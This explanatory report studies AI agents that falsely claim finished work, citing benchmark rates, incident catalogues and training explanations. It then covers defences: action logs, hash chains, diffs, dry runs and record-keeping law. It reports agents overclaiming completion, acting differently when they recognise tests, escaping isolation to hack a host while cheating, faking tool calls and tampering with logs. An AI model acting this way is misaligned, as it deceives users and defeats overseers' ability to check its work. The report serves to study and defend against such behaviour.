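Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern. In one test, a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This description and these figures come from the website Digital Applied (2026), which analysed Fable 5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model).

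This is a large improvement, but it did not carry over to OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. In Anthropic's test, the failures are already in the session the model has to summarise, so the model can see the problem, as it can in *AgentDecept*. A user who read only the 4.6% figure would expect far more accurate reports on a long review than Fable 5 provided.

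Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This judgement compares the model's overall risk with that of earlier models, and it is compatible with frequent false claims about file reviews. According to Smyth and colleagues, the card also says that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They add that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

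Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This finding does not measure how often the model makes false reports without being told to. None of the rates in this section comes from Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and earlier models differ too much from one another to assume that the newest ones behave like them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the two models communicated more clearly than earlier versions, but this does not show that their reports are accurate.

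Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and points out that the company gives little indication of how the models' behaviour changed. If recognising a test makes a model more careful, its reports in ordinary use will be worse than the laboratory figures suggest. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this effect with neutral, realistic instructions, but they could not rule it out.

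### Documented incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

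The catalogue shows that such behaviour occurs outside tests designed to provoke it, since METR excluded those tests, but it cannot show how often. Eighteen cases come from METR's evaluations of models' abilities, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared two anonymously. A company that investigates and publishes more incidents will have more entries, whether or not its models behave worse.

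METR found no case among the 44 in the catalogue in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had denied an action it had taken, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Possible causes in training

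Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that a grader scores highly. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could lead to overclaiming.

A grader may reward work that only looks complete. Suppose one agent reads 100 of 240 proofs and admits it, while another reads the same 100 and claims to have read them all. A grader given only the final responses may score the second higher, and training will then favour false claims and penalise disclosure. The incentive to make false claims grows with the difficulty of the task, because doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes almost none. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure of success without achieving the intended goal.

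The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's finding that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks, and research in which training on human ratings improved models' ability to convince people more than it improved their accuracy. These findings make the explanation plausible for other models, but Smyth and colleagues could not check it because they did not have access to the training of the models they tested.

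The other explanation is that the model could have learned to make false claims even if training never rewarded one. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Learning to complete tasks and learning to claim completion would then have produced the same behaviour and the same scores. If the model learned to claim completion, the difference would show only when it was given a long or tedious task. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

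There is less evidence for this account. Researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in other settings, and it fits the results from OverclaimBench, in which agents overclaimed on long tasks without pressure to do so. But rewarding false claims in training would produce the same results. Training records could help distinguish the two explanations, because they should contain false claims with high scores if the cause is specification gaming, but few or no false claims if it is goal misgeneralisation.

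Neither explanation fully accounts for why the agents stopped reading. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which training on short tasks led agents to finish early even when they had room to continue. An agent could have this habit and still report honestly where it stopped, so the unfinished work and the false report may have separate causes. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead after leaving a review incomplete.

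### Results of training against false claims

After finding the problem in o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came out after this change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the user in 93.6% of them.

The training may still have had an effect. Smyth and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare, and the rates might otherwise have been higher. Learning to report that a task is impossible, for example because a file is missing, also does not necessarily teach a model to report that it stopped a long task after 100 files. But the results do show that the training did not make these models reliable on long reviews.

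In *AgentDecept*, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 1.7%, compared with 15.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate could be a sign of progress, but the models differ in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test which difference caused it.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, because all of this later training pressures models to appear finished. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then behaved badly in other ways. Standard safety training removed the bad behaviour in chat-like tests, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

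One proposal is to compare an agent's final report with evidence from its full record, so that developers can tell whether training has made reports more accurate or has only improved the agent's work. A grader with the record could give a lower score to an agent that read 100 proofs but claimed to have read 240. This depends on the record being accurate. OpenAI had meant to keep some agents isolated, but in 2026 they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with those records. METR later found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

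## Action logs: who writes them and what they leave out

A user can check an agent's report against the action log, but only if the log is accurate and has no important gaps. Its accuracy and completeness depend on where actions are recorded. Up to four places can hold a record of an agent's action: the model's own text, the harness, the computer's operating system, and any outside service that received a request.

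### Four places to record an action

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text | Plans, reasons and claims about the work | Anything the model does not write down or gets wrong |
| Harness | Each tool call and the result that came back | What happens inside a program that a call starts, and anything after the result |
| Operating system | Files changed, programs started and network connections opened | The purpose of an action, and events on other companies' computers |
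| Outside service | Requests that arrived and what the service did with them | Actions on the user's own computer |

Suppose the invoice agent deletes the 14 files by writing and running a script instead of calling a delete tool. The harness log then contains one entry for running the script, along with any text the script printed, but no entries for the individual deletions. The operating system can record all 14, but on most computers an administrator has to turn on that kind of recording first. If the agent works under the user's account, that record may not separate the agent's deletions from the user's.

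The harness log is usually the most convenient for a user because it contains only the agent's actions, in order. Only the model's text includes reasons, but those reasons may be wrong. An outside service often has the best evidence of the final outcome, though the user may not be able to see its records.

### A correct entry for an email that failed

When the agent emails the supplier, its mail program sends the message to the user's mail service, which replies "accepted". This means only that the service has received the message and will try to deliver it. The service then contacts the supplier's mail server, which in this example rejects the message because the address does not exist.

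| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harness, call 8 | Send email to supplier. Result: accepted |
| User's mail service, at the same moment | Message accepted for delivery |
| User's mail service, some time later | Supplier's server refused the message: no such address. Bounce notice sent to user |

The harness entry is correct and unaltered, and it describes the call in full. A reader would misread it only by taking "accepted" to mean "received".

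The refusal came too late to be included in that entry, but the harness could save the message's ID, a code attached to each email that bounce notices normally repeat. A program could later use the ID to match the notice to call 8 and record the failure in a new entry. Even a confirmed delivery would not show that anyone at the supplier had opened the email, so the user still has to decide how much evidence the task needs.

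### Completeness

A log is complete if the system records every consequential action the agent could take. If the agent had an unrecorded way to act, the log might still contain everything it did, but a reader could not know that nothing was missing. Completeness therefore depends on how the system is built, and nobody can establish it by reading the entries.

Builders can make a log more complete by closing the routes that bypass it. For example, the agent might work on an isolated computer whose only connection to the outside runs through a gateway, a program that logs every request. If the gateway also holds the password to the mail account, the agent cannot send an email without leaving an entry. In their tests of file reviews, Smyth and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated container and blocked internet access except to a short list of services the agent needed in order to run.

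Isolation can fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. After such an escape, the original recorder may still work correctly but miss the most important actions.

A log's completeness matters most when a reader draws a conclusion from a missing entry. The log of the invoice task has no entry for the accounts check, which suggests that the check never ran. That conclusion is safe only if the agent had no unrecorded way to run it. If the agent had run the check inside another script, the log would still have no entry for it.

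In the runs that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents often delegated work to subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The coding products store subagents' activity in different ways, so the researchers collected those separate records and added them to the main log. Otherwise, they would have counted files as unopened when a subagent had read them, and might have labelled some truthful reports as overclaims. A user who opens only the main agent's log can overlook a file that a subagent deleted.

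### Whether the agent writes any of the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the agent does not write the log in an ordinary harness. It still supplies much of the log's content, because it names the files it creates and writes the commands it runs. If it writes a script called "check_accounts" that only prints "no errors", the log will correctly record that "check_accounts" ran and printed "no errors".

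Some action log entries record the agent's own claims. Some harnesses give the agent a task list, which it updates with tool calls as it works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 24,066 such calls in 1,211 sessions. When an agent marks "run accounts check" as finished, the harness correctly records that the agent marked it. This entry is no better evidence that the check ran than the same statement in the report, though a reader may trust it more because it appears in the action log.

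An agent might also alter the record itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists no cases of erased logs, but this is weak reassurance because successful erasures are the incidents a catalogue is least likely to include. In the Hugging Face case, METR (2026) found falsified tool calls in some of the agents' transcripts.

In some setups the agent helps produce the log, so a user cannot assume that the log is independent of the agent. The safest setups put the recorder on a machine that the agent cannot reach and record what ran as well as what the agent requested. Comparing two independent records also helps. If the harness log contains 12 deletions and the operating system's record contains 14, someone should find out why, even if each record looks normal by itself.

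### Hash chains

Computer scientists worked on protecting logs from intruders long before AI agents existed. Many of their designs rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an unknown input from its hash.

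A hash chain gives every log entry a hash that depends on all the entries before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function, h(n) is the hash stored with entry n, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. For the invoice log, the chain includes:

- h(3) = H(h(2), "deleted 12 files")
- h(4) = H(h(3), "deleted 2 files")
- h(5) = H(h(4), "opened the accounts-check script")
- h(8) = H(h(7), "sent email, accepted")

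Now suppose someone wants to hide the two extra deletions and removes entry 4.

1. If they leave the other stored hashes alone, a checking program finds the gap at once. It combines h(3) with the entry about opening the script, and the result does not match the stored h(5).
2. To avoid this, they recalculate the hash of every later entry. The log now has seven entries and no internal errors, but it ends in a different hash.
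3. Anyone who kept the original h(8) can compare it with the new final hash and see that the log has changed.

The third step works only if somebody else holds h(8). If the only copy is on the same machine as the log, whoever rewrites the log can replace h(8) too. Another company or the user's phone can hold a copy without seeing the log, because a SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long and contains none of the entries in readable form.

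The holder also needs the latest hash, because with only h(3) they could confirm the first three entries but not detect changes to later ones. Cutting entries off the end is easier than removing one from the middle. If someone deletes entry 8, the first seven still form a valid chain ending in h(7), and only a person who holds h(8) could tell that entry 8, which recorded an email, is missing.

A mismatch does not identify the missing entry or restore it, so researchers call such logs tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Recovering the two file names requires a second copy of the log.

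### Intruders and dishonest record-keepers

An outside party cannot always receive a new hash after every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for protecting a log on a machine that an attacker might capture. With this method, the attacker cannot read the entries from before the break-in, or change or destroy them without detection.

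A logging system can protect earlier entries from forgery by combining a hash chain with secret keys that keep changing. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same key. The logging machine uses the key to produce a check code for an entry, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the current key. Because the hash cannot be reversed, they cannot recover the earlier keys and so cannot forge codes for the first 100 entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute the later keys and check every code.

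However, the attacker can forge any entry written after the break-in. For an agent's log, this means the method protects only the entries written before the agent gains control of the logging machine. If the agent controls that machine from the start, the method protects none of the log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses a different threat, in which the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest. Clients send the organisation events to record, and independent auditors challenge it to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before.

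A plain chain makes these proofs slow, since checking one old entry can mean recalculating every hash after it. Crosby and Wallach used a tree instead. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, a program hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash. To prove that entry 4 is among the eight invoice entries, the log-keeper supplies only three other hashes: one for entry 3, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with entry 4 and checks that the result equals the top hash. For a log of about a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, the system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second, which is fast enough for agents that make a few dozen calls in a session.

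A tamper-evident log needs auditors. If no one asks for a proof, a dishonest log-keeper can show one version of the log to the user and another to everyone else. A company that advertises such a log of its agents' work gives users little protection unless someone outside the company keeps the hashes and checks them.

Both designs show whether an entry has changed since it was logged, but not whether it was true at the time. If the harness had recorded "ran the accounts check, no errors" as entry 5, the chain would have protected that false entry just like the true ones. Crosby and Wallach assume that the clients submitting events are honest, and in an agent system the harness is the client. A tool call falsified before it is hashed still gets a valid hash. A hash chain also cannot make up for an incomplete log, because an action that never reaches the recorder has no entry.

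### What the entries mean to a reader

An accurate, complete and unaltered log can still be hard to understand. The entry for the fourth call might contain a delete command, two file names and the result "done". No single entry shows that the agent deleted two genuine invoices. To find that out, the user would have to go back to the results of the second call, in which the agent compared the files, and see that these two did not match any others. If the harness saved the commands but not their results, the user could not find this out from the log.

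Smyth and colleagues also needed the returned text, not just the commands, to tell whether an agent had opened a file. Records of agents that click through programs on a screen can be even harder to interpret. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered using GUI-Odyssey, a collection of such sessions, but rejected it because each step consists of only an action type and screen coordinates, with no explanation from the agent. A click recorded at 812 pixels from the left and 440 from the top could be on "cancel" or "pay now", and a reader would need a screenshot from that moment to know which.

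Important failures may also leave no distinctive entry. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible for what, or to people not exercising the oversight they are supposed to. For example, a log might show that a manager clicked "approve" at 10:42, but not whether the manager believed a colleague had already checked the files. More detailed logging could provide some evidence, such as how long the manager had the files open, but it would also make the log longer and record more about the manager.

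The length of action logs is already a problem. A typical session has 59 actions, so reading its log at ten seconds per entry would take a user about ten minutes, and many entries take longer than that to understand. Most entries are also routine. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, only about one action in 310 matched a pattern for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, so someone reading every entry would typically get through several sessions before finding one.

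A filter that shows only those commands would save a lot of time, but it would find only the kinds of command its designer anticipated. A filter for deletions of whole folders, for example, could miss a command that deletes two named invoices. Asking another AI model to summarise the log is more flexible, and that model would not be reporting on its own work, but the user would again be relying on a written account. A display can also link each claim in the report to the log entries behind it, so the user has less to read but can still check the evidence.

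### The case for records outside the agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) made an early case for such records. It examined identifiers that show which agent is behind a request, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, these mechanisms should sit outside the agent because nobody can assume that it describes itself reliably. Later findings on overclaiming strengthen that argument, and the falsified transcripts show that running the mechanisms in a different program is not enough if the agent can still reach them.

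The main objection to keeping logs with an outside company is privacy. A full log of an agent's work on someone's email contains much of the email. Storing the log outside protects it from the agent but exposes it to the company's staff and to anyone who breaks in. Giving the company only the hashes avoids most of this exposure but leaves the readable copy somewhere less secure. Schneier and Kelsey's method also encrypts the entries, which suits a log that few people need to read but is less convenient for a user who wants to read it every day.

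### Legal duties to keep records

The logging rule in the European Union's AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

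Providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Data protection law can change these periods.

None of these duties applies yet. Under amendments the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

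An agent that tidies invoices would normally fall outside both groups. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the definition of a deployer, which also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The three articles on logs place duties on providers and deployers but don't give the person who reads an agent's report a right to see the log.

A U.S. bill comes closer to meeting that person's needs. Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. It concerns agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, for example by shopping or managing accounts. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would have to keep real-time auditable records, and users could not waive that duty. The firm expects the bill to change in committee.

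The discussion draft that Warner published in June on the U.S. Senate's website would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it did on the user's behalf and provide them on request, except for any the user had told it to delete. A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year, so an agent working only on files on the user's own computer would not be covered. Regulators would treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

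The draft requires the agent to keep records and its provider to take reasonable measures to ensure it does. The clause does not require a separate recorder or an outside holder of hashes. Another provision would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, identify or write technical standards for auditable records of agents' actions. Those standards could add such requirements, and they would also have to define what counts as a record of an action. A user whose email bounced could ask for the records under the record-keeping clause and receive an entry showing that the agent had sent it.

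## Diffs: showing what changed instead of what was said

A diff shows how two versions of something differ without relying on the agent's own account. It also spares the reader from working out the combined result of a long list of commands. But it covers only what the diff program compared, and it does not show how the differences came about.

### How a program computes a diff

*An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) describes a program that looks for the smallest set of line changes that turns one file into another. Making the fewest changes means keeping as many lines as possible, so the program finds the longest common subsequence of the two files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also use the longest common subsequence to compare plans with logs.

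Suppose an agent edits a five-line payment note:

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier: Hale Ltd | Supplier: Hale Ltd |
| 2 | Amount: £400 | Amount: £4,000 |
| 3 | Due: 1 May | Due: 1 May |
| 4 | Approved by: Priya | Status: unpaid |
| 5 | Status: unpaid | |

Comparing line 4 with line 4 and line 5 with line 5 would make the status look different, although it only moved up. To avoid this, the simplest method calculates P(i, j), the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. P is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise:

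- If old line i and new line j are the same, P(i, j) = 1 + P(i − 1, j − 1).
- If they differ, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i − 1, j) and P(i, j − 1).

| Old line | New line 1 (supplier) | New line 2 (£4,000) | New line 3 (due) | New line 4 (status) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supplier) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (£400) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (due) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (approved) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (status) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

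The bottom right cell shows that the versions share three lines. Working back from that cell identifies them as the supplier, the due date and the status. The other two old lines are removals, and the remaining new line is an addition:

```
  Supplier: Hale Ltd
- Amount: £400
+ Amount: £4,000
  Due: 1 May
- Approved by: Priya
  Status: unpaid
```

Comparing two files of 5,000 lines each would take a table of 25 million cells, so Hunt and McIlroy's program saves time by examining only the matches that affect the result.

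An agent that deleted the note and retyped it would produce the same diff as one that changed only these lines. The diff also shows the missing approval no more prominently than a corrected spelling.

### The invoice folder

The invoice folder's diff lists the names of the 14 deleted files but does not show which 12 were duplicates. The comparison program could check whether each deleted file has an identical copy among the 26 that remain. It would find copies of the 12 duplicates but not of the other two, which it could list first.

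The diff requires a copy of the original folder that the agent cannot change. If the agent could also delete the two invoices from that copy, the diff would show only 12 removals.

The diff contains no trace of the accounts check or the email, neither of which would change the folder.

### Previews and dry runs

A program can also show a diff before it changes anything. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other computing infrastructure, works from a file that describes the infrastructure the user wants. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the file, and lists the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the file. It does not carry out those changes. Programmers call this a dry run.

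A preview can reveal consequences that are hard to guess from the request. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one secret key. Terraform cannot update the affected object in place, so the preview lists one object to destroy and one to create. This object only generates random names, but a user would want the same warning about a database. Where a detail does not exist yet, the preview shows "known after apply" instead.

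The infrastructure may also change between the preview and the action, and HashiCorp warns that the final effect can then differ from the preview. If a user saves a plan, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has a new version. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that each version of the record has a serial number, and the number in the plan must match the latest one. This check doesn't examine the servers themselves, so an old plan still passes if a colleague alters a server by hand and nobody updates the record.

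A saved preview can therefore guarantee which actions will run, but not their effects. Suppose a preview lists the deletion of "invoice-31.pdf", and a colleague then saves a corrected invoice under that name. The deletion would match the preview but destroy a file the user had never seen. A stricter tool could store a hash of each file with the preview and stop if the contents had changed. A preview of the supplier's email could show the address and the text, but not that the message would bounce.

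### Databases, calendars and accounts

Programs can compare databases as well as text files. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They saved the database before and after each task and sorted the differences into added, deleted and modified records. A modified record has the same ID but different contents.

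Task designers listed the changes each task should produce. An agent failed the whole task if it made any other change, apart from details such as update times. An agent that created the right meeting but deleted an unrelated one would score zero. *ClawsBench* (2026) also compares databases before and after a task, instead of judging an agent by its text.

This kind of comparison can expose a false report. In one of Pysklo and colleagues' tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a shared hub. It tried the wrong functions, received empty responses and claimed success anyway. The task failed because the database did not contain the required changes.

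An ordinary user seldom has a list of expected changes to compare with the diff, so they must decide which changes look wrong. Pysklo and colleagues gave each run its own copy of the service, so every difference came from the agent. An ordinary user may share an account with other people, and the diff of a shared calendar would mix their changes with the agent's.

Business software can also make further changes automatically. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and support requests. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. An automatic rule lowers the employee's security clearance because they now have more than three items, and another rule takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded.

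The researchers gave some agents a list of every changed database entry, with its old and new values. With this list, the four models completed 14% to 30% of tasks without breaking a constraint, compared with 2% to 8% when they saw only the ordinary responses. Even the best model still failed most of the tasks. The list could also be too long for a person to read, since one call in the study caused 88 recorded changes across four tables.

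### What a diff cannot show

A diff usually doesn't show that an agent read private data, because reading a file doesn't change its contents. If the invoice agent opened a payroll file while looking for duplicates, the user would need an action log or an operating system record to find out that the agent had seen everyone's salary.

A diff can also miss messages. A sent email would show up in a diff of the user's mailbox but not in a diff of the invoice folder. Deleting a calendar event can send cancellations to all the guests, but the calendar's diff shows only the missing event. Pysklo and colleagues left notifications out of their copies of the services because notifications did not matter to the test. They could matter more than the deletion to a user whose clients have just received ten cancellations.

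A before-and-after diff doesn't show changes that an agent makes and then undoes. Suppose an agent makes a folder public at two o'clock and private again at three. Diffs of the folder's contents and sharing settings would both be empty, even if a stranger had downloaded the files in between. Saving more versions would help only if the program happened to save one during that hour.

A diff may also miss effects on outside systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a web request that starts background jobs, contacts other services, writes files and changes a database. A diff of the database would show only the database change.

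Even a complete diff shows only the code's text, not what the code does. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) criticises traditional review tools for not showing a change's likely effect when the program runs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that reviewers also need to know about parts of the project that the change does not include. In the payment note, removing "Approved by: Priya" might be harmless or might break a program that pays only approved invoices. Some characters can also make code display differently from how it runs, and review tools now warn about them.

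### Descriptions that do not match the code

Programmers often see an agent's description and a diff side by side in a pull request. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that clearly did not match the code.

The researchers used a score from 0 to 1 that combined three signals:

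score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type signal checks, for example, whether a pull request that mentions tests also changes any test files. The task-type signal compares the wording with the kind of work, such as fixing a bug. The researchers flagged any pull request that scored below 0.61.

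They checked the method against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. About 74% of the flagged cases were real mismatches, but the method found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. Applying those rates to the whole collection would raise the estimate from 1.7% to about 2.4%. This correction is rough because the sample had a different mix of cases from the full collection. The score also cannot detect when an agent names the right files but wrongly claims to have fixed the bug.

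Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or incomplete text.

These rates are much lower than those in OverclaimBench, but the two studies examine different claims. A reader can check "I added a test" by looking for a new test file in the diff, but OverclaimBench tests claims like "I read all 221 files", which a diff cannot contradict.

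Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for flagged pull requests after allowing for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but their analysis does not show why reviewers rejected the work. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches. Some of the work may also have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

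### Large changes and missed defects

Reviewers have to divide their attention among all the files in a diff. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file. For each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment were 8.7% lower. If this pattern held throughout and a file in a five-file change had a 20% chance of receiving a comment, a file in a 25-file change would have about a 4% chance.

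Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to add. Rahman and colleagues therefore also looked at which files later appeared in bug fixes. That risk was lowest for files in changes of around ten files and higher in very small and very large changes. The researchers suggest that a very small change may lack the context a reviewer needs. These are associations, and the researchers do not recommend ten files as a universal target.

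Controlled experiments give more direct but mixed evidence. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that reviewers were significantly more effective on small changes. But in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues split a change into coherent parts and found that reviewers reported fewer false problems but didn't find more real defects. Splitting a large change may therefore not fully restore the attention reviewers lose because of its size.

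A file's position in a review can also affect whether reviewers find its defects. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review five files containing two planted defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for some participants. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other defect.

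Another warning sign is a change that spreads across many directories. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of the Chromium OS project, found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change affected more directories. Some companies also set rough limits on the size of a change. Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large. An agent can write 1,000 lines in minutes, so a team that wants to stay within such limits has to tell the agent where to stop.

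### Batch review and step-by-step approval

In batch review, an agent finishes a unit of work and presents all of it as one diff. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this because it lets people judge related actions together, and they expect it to reduce approval fatigue. They do not test batch review in the paper.

In the invoice task, a user approving each step separately might take the request to delete the last two files as a cleanup of duplicates the agent had missed. A batch diff could show those two among all 14 files and mark them as having no remaining copy.

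The user has to review the changes before they take effect, because a later review can only show what was lost. The agent could work on a copy of the folder and replace the original after the user approves. It could save the email to the supplier as a draft, but it could not preview a live conversation this way.

Batch review also delays correction. If the agent misunderstands "duplicate" at the start, a prompt before the first deletion could reveal the mistake, whereas a batch review could come after an hour of wasted work. Longer batches also produce larger diffs, which the code review studies suggest people review less attentively. If a batch includes unrelated work, those changes can make an important edit even harder to notice.

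When an agent can work on a copy, showing the user small batches of related changes seems better than prompting for every action, because the user sees the combined result and makes fewer decisions. Prompts are more useful before irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, because a diff would come too late. However, most of the evidence for this combination comes from studies of code review, and an invoice folder or calendar may need batches of a different size.

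## Clickjacking and spoofing: who controls the screen

A diff or approval prompt protects a user only if the agent can't change how it looks or where the user's click goes. Browser makers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because a browser displays its own messages in the same window as pages written by strangers.

### From copied websites to hijacked clicks

*Web Spoofing* (Felten, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) described how an attacker could give a victim a "shadow copy" of the entire Web. Every page the victim visited passed through the attacker's machine, so the attacker could read passwords and alter what the victim and the real sites sent each other. The researchers built a working demonstration.

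Victims had little chance of detecting this, because an attacker could imitate the signs they relied on. *Web Spoofing Revisited* (Ye, Yuan and Smith, 2002) lists among these signs the address bar, the icon for an encrypted connection, security warnings and how quickly a page responded. Felten and colleagues had already shown that a malicious server could forge some of them.

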